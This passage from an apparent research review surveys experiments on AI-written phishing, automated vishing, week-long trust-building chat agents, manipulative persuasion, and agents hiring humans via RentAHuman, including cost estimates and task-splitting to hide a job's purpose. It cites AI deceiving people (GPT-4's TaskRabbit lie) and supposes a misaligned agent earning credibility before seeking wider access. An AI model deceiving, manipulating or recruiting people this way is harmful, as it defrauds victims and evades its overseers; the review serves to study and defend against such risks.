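The two studies also used different human benchmarks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether AI has caught up with human experts. Heiding's experts wrote one email, an offer to join a cross-disciplinary research project, and sent it to everyone in their group. In 11 of the 24 copies, a formatting error turned much of the text into a link, and eight of those 11 people clicked. The AI tool therefore matched a single email written for academics in general. At Braunschweig, the expert wrote to each person separately, and the models did much worse than the expert.

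Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025) describes a test on older people that Heiding helped reporters run. The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails aimed at older people in general, then sent the nine that seemed most likely to work to 108 volunteers. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, and four of the nine emails drew no clicks. The result is close to the 12% for Heiding's control group, which suggests that volunteering alone does not produce a rate of 54%, though the two groups differ in age and much else. For comparison, the security company Proofpoint told Reuters that 5.8% of the millions of test emails its clients sent to their own employees in 2024 succeeded.

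### Details that help and details that arouse suspicion

The field experiments compared personalised emails with generic ones but could not show which personal details accounted for the difference. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) varied the details one step at a time. To avoid sending such messages to real workplaces, the study asked participants to judge emails they knew were simulated.

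The 180 participants were working adults in the United States. Each gave their employer, job title, some of their duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. The first level used only the participant's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third their duties, and the fourth the coworker and the project. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

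The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% at the first level to 43.0% at the fourth. Francia and colleagues estimate that the odds of this answer rose by 28% with each level. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 28% rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the share. Most of the increase came at the fourth level, the only one that differed clearly from the first. Emails in which a named person mentioned the real coworker had the highest share, 47.3%, but all of these were at the fourth level, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the coworker's name from that of the project.

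Wrong details had the opposite effect. About a third of the participants' comments on personalisation were negative, usually because something did not fit. One participant who did not write lesson plans was asked to bring some. Another got a message from an events team that their workplace did not have. The participants had supplied accurate facts themselves, so these errors came from what the model added. An agent working from web pages would start with worse information and would seldom find both a coworker's name and a project that the coworker and the target shared.

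Participants were often suspicious of the request itself as well. About three quarters of their comments on what an email asked them to do were negative. So were nearly all their comments on the channel, for instance because colleagues normally shared documents through Microsoft Teams. Outsiders can rarely learn such habits from public pages.

Among answers other than opening the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the first level to 28% at the fourth, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. This shift would help an agent that tries one employee after another, even when an email fails, because deleting an email doesn't warn anyone else. The survey asked people what they would do and included no legitimate emails, so the differences between levels are more informative than the percentages. It did not test whether real employees would report less often.

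### What a click does not show

A person who opens a link has not yet given anything away. The compliance rate is the share of people who do what the attacker ultimately wants, such as entering a password, paying or installing a program, and it may be far lower than the click rate. Heiding's links led to a survey about the study and Czybik's to a page of security advice, so neither experiment measured compliance.

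Some people click without believing the message. Eleven recipients of AI-personalised emails at Braunschweig filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and curiosity was the strongest motive they gave, though this was a small, self-selected group. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on an offer of discounts in the Reuters test and could not explain why, saying, "I don't really need a discount." The previous Christmas, Gan had entered credit card details in a real scam to pay a supposed delivery fee. The bank blocked the $200 charge, so the fraudster got nothing, but a study that measured clicks or entered card details would have counted the scam as a success.

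Heiding and colleagues ran into this gap when they tried to estimate whether AI phishing pays. In simplified form, their calculation is

$$\text{expected profit per email} = m\,p\,q - c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the recipient clicks, $q$ the chance that a click leads to a payoff, $m$ the size of the payoff and $c$ the cost of the email. They took $m$ to be $136, from an industry estimate, and put the running cost at $0.05, of which $0.04 paid for the AI models. For $q$ they found no credible figures, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers: 0.6% at the low end, 2.35% in the middle and 7.9% at the high end.

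With the middle value and a click rate of 54%, each email brings in about $1.73. With Czybik's 10% it brings in about $0.32, which is still well above the running cost. But if only one click in a thousand led to a payoff, an email with a 10% click rate would bring in little more than one cent and lose money. Profitability therefore depends on the share of clicks that lead to a payoff, which nobody has measured well. Data on how often shoppers buy is a poor guide to how often victims hand over a password.

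The calculation would be different for an AI agent working alone. Heiding and colleagues allowed one minute of a person's time for each automated email. At the average US wage that minute costs $0.58, more than ten times the running cost, and in their low-conversion case it made AI phishing less profitable than an ordinary job. An agent working alone would avoid that expense. But the calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, and an agent may find that part harder than a criminal does because it needs somewhere to receive the money. An agent that wants an approval or an errand may need a reply rather than a click, and these experiments did not count replies.

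### More convincing, or only cheaper

Rachel Tobac runs SocialProof, a company that tests other firms' defences by trying to deceive their staff. In WIRED's *5 AI Models Tried to Scam Me* (April 2026), Tobac doubted that AI had made attacks more convincing, but said it let one attacker reach many more people. Tobac thought AI was especially good at the research needed to find suitable targets.

The experiments largely support this view when AI is compared with a skilled person. At Braunschweig, the human researcher's emails did more than twice as well as the models', and an AI-written generic email did no better than a human-written one. Heiding's tool matched the experts but didn't beat them. The saving from automation was much larger than any gain in effectiveness. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand, while the automated version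 cost a few cents.

The Braunschweig figures allow a rough comparison of cost per click. Seven minutes spent writing an email by hand costs about $4 at the US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, or roughly $17 per click. At their global average wage of $2.25 an hour, a click on a handwritten email costs about $1.10. A click on an AI-personalised email costs about $0.30. These figures exclude the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at about $16,000 for their own tool. They estimated that a phisher would have to target between about 2,800 and 46,000 people to recover that cost, depending on how many clicks paid off.

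Cheaper personalisation could make the average attack more convincing, though, even if the best attacks don't improve. Most people are not worth 34 minutes of a criminal's time. Czybik and colleagues cite a figure from the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails. If personalisation costs three cents, people who used to get only generic messages may start to get personalised ones, which were about twice as likely to work at Braunschweig.

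How much this helps an agent depends on who it needs to deceive. If any of a thousand employees would do, a low click rate may be enough, because one success can give the agent access. If it needs one particular maintainer or finance director, low cost helps little and the quality of the message matters more. Heiding and colleagues make a similar exception for attacks on one important person, such as the 2016 email that deceived John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

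The models in these experiments are also old by the standards of late 2026. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o. Czybik and colleagues generated their personalised emails with models small enough to run on one graphics processor. WIRED's demonstration was more recent, but its models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the models it tested sometimes produced gibberish, and another AI model stood in for the victim.

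Early generations of AI models quickly got better at writing phishing emails. In an experiment Heiding led with GPT-4 and 112 participants, the model's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, compared with up to 79% for emails by human experts. A year later, Heiding's tool matched human experts, though the comparison used a different human-written email. The researchers also said they would have left 25% of the AI emails unchanged in 2023 and 71% in 2024.

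More advanced models may well exceed the human researcher's 24.2%, which Czybik and colleagues treat as an upper bound, because that researcher had seven minutes per person and an agent can spend hours. In their own small trial, ChatGPT already wrote better profiles than the local models. Stronger models should confuse fewer namesakes, invent fewer departments and make better use of a long profile. They will improve less where the missing fact is not public, such as whether a finance team ever accepts a change of bank details by email.

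## Winning trust in conversation, by text and by voice

In a conversation, an agent can ask for facts it lacks and explain away whatever looks odd. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment only after the TaskRabbit worker raised a doubt. In an email, the agent has to anticipate the recipient's doubts, such as why the request did not come through the usual channel, and it may never find out that it guessed wrong about how an office works.

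An agent that converses can also become familiar to a person before asking for anything, start with a request too small to be worth refusing, and try a different request after a refusal. But a conversation also gives the person time to ask an awkward question or consult a colleague. Experiments that recorded people's final actions give some idea of whether the agent or the person benefits more.

### Phone calls that ask for a secret

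Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by voice call. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built ViKing, a system that does this without a human caller. Software transcribes what the other person says, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply in the character the operator has chosen, and a speech program reads the reply aloud over the call.

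The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each to play a secretary at an invented company. The secretaries were given public facts about the company and some fictitious secrets. ViKing rang each of them three times. In two calls it posed as someone with a legitimate request, such as a courier who needed the address. In the other it tried to get the chief executive's direct number, or the secretary's password or social security number. The participants did not know that the callers were automated.

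Participants gave up the secret in 124 of the 240 fraudulent calls (52%). The researchers had divided the participants into four groups of 60 and warned each group more strongly than the one before.

| Instructions before the calls | Disclosed the secret |
|---|---|
| Act professionally | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Also: secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
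| Also: examples, such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| A new video with a stronger warning, which added that the company had already suffered such attacks by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The 77% is the least informative of these figures, because nobody had told that group to keep anything secret. Many real secretaries might give a polite caller a direct number, as 18 of the 20 in that group did. But 14 also gave away their password, which is harder to excuse. Naming the items to protect seems to have helped, but the drop from 38% to 33% is small enough to be chance. Minutes after hearing the strongest warning, 6 of 20 still gave away the password.

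ViKing was less effective at overcoming resistance. Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average and failed ones about 127. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer call gives people more chances to notice something wrong. Successful calls may also be shorter because people who comply at once end the call early. In either case, the call lengths are not evidence that ViKing often persuaded reluctant people. When one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, ViKing invented a name and some past meetings, and the participant ended the call. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and ViKing then hung up. Its instructions were not to insist too much, so the experiment didn't test what a more persistent agent could have obtained from the colleague.

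After learning that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that figure, since *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners could not tell synthetic scam voices from human ones. But if the figure is even roughly right, many people gave secrets to a caller they suspected was a machine. They may not have suspected fraud, because automated calls from real companies are common.

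The participants were playing a part, so they lost nothing by disclosing a made-up password, and all of them had agreed beforehand to take part in studies that might involve deception. A real secretary has a job to lose and may know how the chief executive's business partners usually get in touch, but has seldom heard a warning a few minutes before the call. The decline from group to group is therefore better evidence than any single percentage. ViKing was also crude by the standards of 2026. It often left about two seconds of silence before replying, and it interrupted people who were spelling out a password, which made those calls more likely to fail.

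### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, an operator spends weeks befriending or courting a stranger by text message before steering them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them trafficked into the work. In one division they examined, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

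To find out whether a model could build trust on its own, the researchers told volunteers they would be chatting with two people on WhatsApp for a week. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent kept daily summaries of the chat so it could refer back to earlier conversations, and it could send the first message after a long silence. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship to friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

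Only 22 volunteers completed the study. About ten (46%) complied with the AI agent and about four (18%) with the human partners. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle game, each with its own pretext, so some of the gap may reflect which app people wanted.

The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, not professional fraudsters, and they chatted as part of their regular work duties. Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI agent, and several praised it as a good listener. They scored it clearly higher than the human partners on emotional trust, but its lead on reliability could be due to chance. The agent's advantage may have come mainly from its constant attention, in which case it would be smaller over a scam worker who faces punishment for missing a quota.

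The agent once forgot a volunteer's name and once introduced itself twice, but the volunteers accepted its excuses about being forgetful. Some volunteers suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them decided that they were not. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each model 100 times whether it was an AI. None said that it was, but the instructions had told them to hide it, so this was not unprompted deception.

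Installing an app for a new friend is closer to what an attacker wants than clicking a link, since a real attacker's app could contain malware. But the study required volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so it couldn't measure how many people would have answered a stranger's first message or kept talking after the second day.

The insiders said that once a victim trusted the operator, senior staff took over to extract the money, because the syndicates considered that stage too important to automate. Automation was also limited because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

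### Tests that ask for money

AI developers have tested that last stage in milder forms. Google DeepMind's Money Talks, one of the dangerous-capability tests that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, used human participants. Dassanayake and colleagues class it as a test of building trust and rapport. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a second model to pay it. This is cheap to repeat and allows comparisons between con artists, but the second model has no money to lose, so its willingness to pay is a poor guide to a person's. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a MakeMePay scenario on people instead. One participant who accepted explained, "The model says I can be refunded if it doesn't work out".

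Google DeepMind has since run much larger experiments with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) expands on results from the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a document similar to a system card. The experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. Another third discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to argue for one side using manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and false promises. The rest talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive.

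Afterwards, depending on the topic, participants could donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group, invest it in the funds they had chosen or spend it on a trial of a supplement. The group, funds and supplements were all invented, but the participants didn't know that. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows roughly what a conversation adds to a written message.

| Topic | Changed sides after cards | Changed sides after manipulative AI | Committed money after cards | Committed money after manipulative AI |
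|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

The figures for changing sides include only people who started on the other side. On every topic, the conversation changed people's opinions more than it changed what they did with their money. The effect on money was statistically significant only for investment, where participants could hope to double a bonus of about a dollar. The conversation made little difference when they had to give up money.

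In the policy discussions, the model also changed similar numbers of minds whether or not it was told to manipulate people, even though 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique with that instruction and 8.8% without it. The model was less successful when it appealed to fear or guilt, though it may have used these appeals more on people who were already resisting. An agent that argues hard for what it needs might therefore do about as well as one that applies pressure.

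### Models against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons of models and people and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness. The results varied with the model, the design of the conversation and the subject.

Two larger experiments gave the human persuaders an incentive to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money while a chat partner argued for one of two answers to each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for persuading the quiz taker. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

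When Claude was the persuader, quiz takers chose the answer it argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Some quiz takers would have picked the wrong answer unaided, so these figures don't measure the share of people deceived. The meaningful result is the ten-point gap, which shows that Claude misled people more effectively than motivated amateurs did. Claude's influence faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' didn't. An agent that repeatedly misleads the same person may lose credibility in a similar way. The WhatsApp agent, by contrast, spent a week building trust before making its request.

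*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders, including the winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. In typed conversations about British policy, the models shifted opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

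The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasive effect, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

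This agrees with an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Akbulut and colleagues summarise it as finding that the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than personalisation or model size. Personalisation had roughly doubled clicks at Braunschweig, but an email has to give one particular recipient a reason to open it, while an argument about immigration can work on almost anyone.

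Presenting many facts is less useful to an agent that needs a favour. A clerk who is unsure about a payment usually wants to know one thing, such as whether the supplier really changed banks, and thirty other claims do not settle it. The advantage also doesn't carry over easily to the telephone, because a reply of 294 words takes about two minutes to speak, and one of ViKing's participants already found that system too wordy.

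### From a changed mind to a costly act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that tested whether changed opinions lead to action. A model talked with people for about seven minutes about a real petition, on topics such as nuclear weapons or farm animals. It was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

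The models and prompts that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The classic technique of leading people through a series of small commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, close to the average for all eight. A model free to mix strategies did best, raising signing by 23.7 points.

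The model mostly got people to act on views they already held. It increased signing mainly among existing supporters of the cause, while it shifted opinion mainly among everyone else. This is somewhat reassuring when an agent needs a person to do something they object to, but less so when the target is a gatekeeper whose job is to help. A help-desk worker already wants callers to get back into their accounts, so an agent with a good pretext doesn't have to change what the worker wants.

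Conversation also raised donations, though by small amounts. In the first petition experiment, it raised the average donation to the campaigning organisation by 8 pence, and by 12 pence among people who had £2 or £4 to give. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. People could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

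That decay matters for a political campaign but much less for an agent that needs one approval on one afternoon. The bigger uncertainty is whether the results hold when more is at stake. Nobody in these experiments could lose more than a few pounds, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the result may differ for large donations. A person asked to send £5,000 to a stranger has reasons to refuse that a £1 donor does not. Charity is also an honest cause with an obvious appeal.

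Many gatekeepers, though, give up almost nothing of their own when they say yes. A clerk who pays an invoice spends the employer's money, and an administrator who resets a password spends none. They risk trouble later if the request proves false, but refusing a genuine request also brings trouble, often sooner. In this respect, ViKing's secretaries, who had nothing at stake and a caller to satisfy, may resemble office workers more than donors do. People asked for their savings are in a different position, and we can infer little about them from experiments with pennies.

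### From paid volunteers to wary strangers

All these experiments paid or recruited people to stay in the conversation. In the policy debates, the typical exchange lasted 14 minutes, which few people would give a stranger who messaged them about a bank transfer. The results therefore describe people who have already agreed to talk. For a stranger, the chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{complies}) = P(\text{engages}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{engages})$$

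and the experiments estimate only the last term.

Attacks could still be economic if few real people stayed on the line. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a fraudulent ViKing call at $0.39, or $1.16 per secret obtained from the group given the strongest warning. If only one real person in ten stayed on the line, and those people behaved like that group, one call in thirty would succeed. Each secret would then cost less than $12, even if every abandoned call cost as much as a full one. As with cheap emails, that would suit an agent that can try hundreds of people, but not one that needs a particular person to comply.

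Wariness probably lowers the second term as well. Akbulut and colleagues let participants believe they were testing an investment or health service, and the WhatsApp volunteers thought they were helping to study online friendship, so neither group had much reason to expect a trick. The researchers did warn the quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, but they still followed deceptive advice more often from Claude than from people. Explicit warnings more than halved disclosure among ViKing's secretaries. General caution may protect people less than knowing exactly what a fraudster will ask for.

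Receptionists and support staff have to answer strangers, so the probability that they reply is close to one. Employees who work with an AI agent every day already know it. Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a misaligned system doing safety research could earn credibility through months of useful work and then present wider access as necessary for the next advance. The closest experiment is the WhatsApp study, but its agent had only a week with participants and did no useful work for them.

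## Hiring people and finding willing helpers

An agent that can pay someone to run an errand may not need to trick them into it. In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 got help for ordinary pay before it lied, but the site was designed for human customers. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software hire people directly.

### From a posted task to payment

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) describes how RentAHuman works. A developer connects an agent to the site. The agent can then search workers' profiles by location and hourly rate and message one of them, or it can post a "bounty", a public task with instructions and a price, and choose among the applicants. The site holds the payment in escrow, so neither side can take the money during the work. The worker does the job and uploads proof, typically a photograph with a time or place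 attached. If the agent accepts the proof, the site releases the money and keeps a share.

The agent can't visit the place, so it depends on that proof. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited listings that were public on 31 May. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 48.5% required action in the physical world, 37.1% asked for a photo and 30.9% asked for something that identified the worker. Workers may therefore have to reveal a good deal about themselves to a requester they know almost nothing about.

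The agent also needs money, which it must get from its operator, earn or steal. Becher reported that workers could be paid in cryptocurrency, but JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, by an Iranian lawyer, reports that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers. The site told the lawyer that bounties were not available in Iran. An agent without access to a bank account or card might face similar obstacles.

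### What the first listings offered

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks that the site showed publicly on 20 February, less than three weeks after its launch. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the tasks paid less than $10. Two people independently labelled every task, and they sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

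| Class of abuse | Tasks | Median price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | creating email accounts in bulk |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | attending job interviews as somebody else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | phoning a public institution to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | following an account |
| Requests for login codes | 1 | $60 | "assistance" with one-time codes |
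| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The $25 median covers every task on the site, and abusive tasks often paid less. The classes are also broad. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance tasks came from one automated system that had workers phone an organisation and report what they learned, and in the published example the worker only had to ask about opening hours. Another task that Mehta and Deshkumar labelled security-relevant was a request to meet someone outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. They included such errands because the same arrangement could serve a harmful purpose, but they report no evidence that these ones did.

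Other listings were much harder to defend. One offered $60 an hour to a person who would pose as somebody else in interviews and daily work meetings, and required discretion. A related listing attracted 72 applications, and one for creating email accounts attracted 87. The applicants wouldn't necessarily have done the work, and some may not have read the details, but the requesters hadn't hidden what the jobs involved.

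Such work long predates AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse, such as creating accounts or solving CAPTCHAs. The six classes in their own table make up about 12% of the listings they collected.

### Who is doing the hiring

Of the 303 tasks, 99 (32.7%) arrived through programmatic channels, which let software use the site without opening its web pages. The site's servers recorded the channel in each account's identifier, so posters could not easily fake it. But the field for the type of requester was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 programmatic ones. One account used three display names, one of which was "Claude". Workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person, a script or an AI agent was employing them. An agent could benefit from this confusion without lying, because the false label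 appears to have been the site's default.

A programmatic post may not come from an autonomous agent. Someone can write a short script that posts twenty tasks from a spreadsheet, or tell a chatbot exactly what to post and approve each listing. Conversely, an agent that operates an ordinary browser would look like a person using the website. Mehta and Deshkumar call 32.7% a lower bound, which is right for the share of posts that were automated, but it could be too high or too low as an estimate of the share that came from autonomous agents.

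They found several further signs of automation. Among programmatic posts, 42% followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 17% of posts made through the website. Some accounts reused near-identical titles. Posts from one system gave workers an address for results that means "this computer", so anything they sent would have gone to their own machine. A person checking the listing would probably have noticed the mistake. These signs are good evidence that software did the posting, but they can't show whether a person or a model decided what to ask for.

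Labels had become more varied by May, when YeckehZaare counted 72 tasks from requesters marked as agents or bots and 676 from requesters marked as human. Users or the platform supplied these labels, and the 72 tasks came from only 20 displayed names. Physical action, proof of location or repeated checks were required in 75.0% of the agent or bot tasks, compared with 55.3% of the human ones, but YeckehZaare chose that comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis.

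People also seem to have been behind some of the supposed agents. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts two days that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent looking for work on the site. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When Rogers hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. According to the article, Rogers got the impression that human founders were micromanaging such bots to promote their companies.

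### Many profiles, little paid work

In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles on its home page but did not say how many jobs had been completed. The fullest claim about that is from March, when the site had about 590,000 registered workers and co-founder Patricia Tani told Becher that they had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Even if that figure is accurate, it amounts to about one job for every 107 workers.

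Other evidence suggests that paid work was rarer still, at least at first. The 303 tasks in February offered 12,049 places for workers, because one listing can seek hundreds of people. Mehta and Deshkumar report in one table that 0.8% of those places had been filled, but elsewhere they give a figure of 295, which would be 2.4%. Of the 37 tasks marked "completed", 35 showed no worker hired. By the end of May, requesters or the site had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings that YeckehZaare retrieved. Two rival marketplaces had one listing between them.

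Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises a harsher investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a researcher who had found the marketplace's internal data unprotected, reported that every profile showed zero bookings and that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates. Die Zeit also spoke to three people who said a bot called Memeothy had hired them. They had approached the bot themselves and dealt with it on X rather than through the marketplace. Artificial Studio uses the story to advertise its own AI tools, so its summary calls for some caution. People may also have found work through the marketplace despite the zero bookings, because its software handles direct bookings separately from public tasks.

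The company's revenue is weak evidence of how many jobs have been completed. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the founder reports reaching $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account, so about 2,000 subscriptions would bring in that much even if nobody hired a worker. The profile lists live projects, including data collection for robotics companies and a laundromat managed by AI, but doesn't give the number of people they paid.

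Many people on the site want this work, but so far there is much less evidence that agents are hiring them. A shortage of other employers wouldn't much hinder an agent with money. The median task in February drew 29 applications, and an agent that paid promptly would presumably stand out. It could also hire through an ordinary gig-work site, as GPT-4 did.

An agent without money might get some work done without paying. Either Mehta or Deshkumar tested this with a job that involved following an Instagram page, doing the task first and then applying with a screenshot. The requester gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that requesters systematically get free work this way, and point to the 35 tasks marked "completed" with nobody hired. But abandoned listings on a new site would look much the same, and a single trial isn't enough to tell which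 explanation is right. An agent that offered payment it never meant to make would be deceiving people, even if it described the task honestly.

### Splitting a job into errands

Suppose an agent is organising a surprise party for a retiring teacher. It pays one person to collect a cake, another to ask whether a hall is free on Friday evening and a third to photograph the car park so that guests can find the entrance. Each worker gets an accurate description of a harmless errand, but only the agent knows that the errands are for a party.

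The JURIST commentary describes how the same method could conceal surveillance, with several workers each noting one ordinary fact about a person's day. Workers who each see only a small part of the job have no reason to refuse it or tell the police, as an accomplice who knew its purpose could. They may not be criminally liable either, because liability usually depends on what someone intended, knew or recklessly ignored. The agent has no legal identity, and the person who deployed it may not have foreseen what it would ask for. JURIST presents this as a gap in the law that agents make worse, since a model can write hundreds of small tasks in the time a person needs to write one email.

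Dassanayake and colleagues count an important omission as deception, so whether the workers have been deceived depends on what they weren't told. The person who collected the cake would hardly mind learning about the party, but someone who had unknowingly helped a stalker would. A useful test is whether the worker would have refused if they had known the purpose.

Splitting a job among several workers also has drawbacks for the agent. If one errand fails, the whole plan may fail. Every worker is a potential witness with a record of the request, and the marketplace can see all the tasks posted from one account, even though each worker sees only their own. An agent could spread the tasks over several accounts, but it would then have to open and fund each one. Some kinds of help can't be divided this way. A clerk who approves a payment knows it is a payment, so an agent that needs the approval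 still has to give them a reason.

### Screening the listings

A marketplace can look for abusive tasks before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and applied them to the 303 tasks they had already labelled. Six looked for wording or details associated with abuse:

- creating accounts
- sharing login details
- moving contact or payment off the site
- obtaining login codes
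- impersonation or unusual confidentiality
- campaigns to gain followers

The seventh rule flagged tasks that required many workers and paid little. Together, the rules flagged 52 tasks, of which the researchers considered 51 abusive and one legitimate.

The result is promising for such crude rules, but it probably overstates how well they would do on new listings. The researchers had read and labelled all the tasks before they wrote the rules, so the rules could reflect the words these posters used. Labelling first was meant to keep the rules from influencing the labels, but the separation was incomplete because the researchers re-examined two borderline tasks that the rules had caught, then confirmed them as abusive. The researchers also don't explain why this test had 51 abusive tasks when the six classes had 35.

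The rules flagged only one of about 250 other tasks by mistake, but the true rate of false alarms could still be around 2%, which on a busy site could mean hundreds of legitimate tasks held up. Posters can also adapt, which is a more serious weakness. The rule about many workers at a low price accounted for 35 of the 52 flags, and a poster could avoid it by dividing a large order into smaller ones. Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge this, and call the rules a minimum rather than a complete defence. Rules applied to one listing at a time would also pass every errand in a well-divided harmful plan, as they would every errand for the surprise party.

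YeckehZaare's audit gives some idea of how often keyword rules misread listings. It compared the rules' results with human judgements of what proof each task required. The rules identified 44 tasks that required proof of identity, while the human reviewers identified 241. For proof of location, the rules identified 169 tasks, about twice as many as the reviewers did. These results may not carry over to detecting abuse, where some of the vocabulary may be more distinctive. A fair test of Mehta and Deshkumar's seven rules would run them, unchanged, on listings that nobody had seen when the rules were written.

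Even imperfect screening would have helped in February. Requests for up to 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed on the site until they ended, even though a simple search for their wording would have found them.

### Help from people who know it is an AI

Some people knowingly help AI systems for no pay. In April 2025 the non-profit Sage started the AI Village, a public experiment in which four agents, each with its own computer, shared a group chat. Sage told them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Over about a month they raised roughly $2,000, most of it for Helen Keller International, which works to prevent blindness and malnutrition. The agents had plenty of human support, since Sage set the goal and provided the computers, and viewers could offer advice in the chat. The money also went to established charities, so the result shows that people will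 respond to an agent's appeal for a good cause, but not that they would fund the agent itself.

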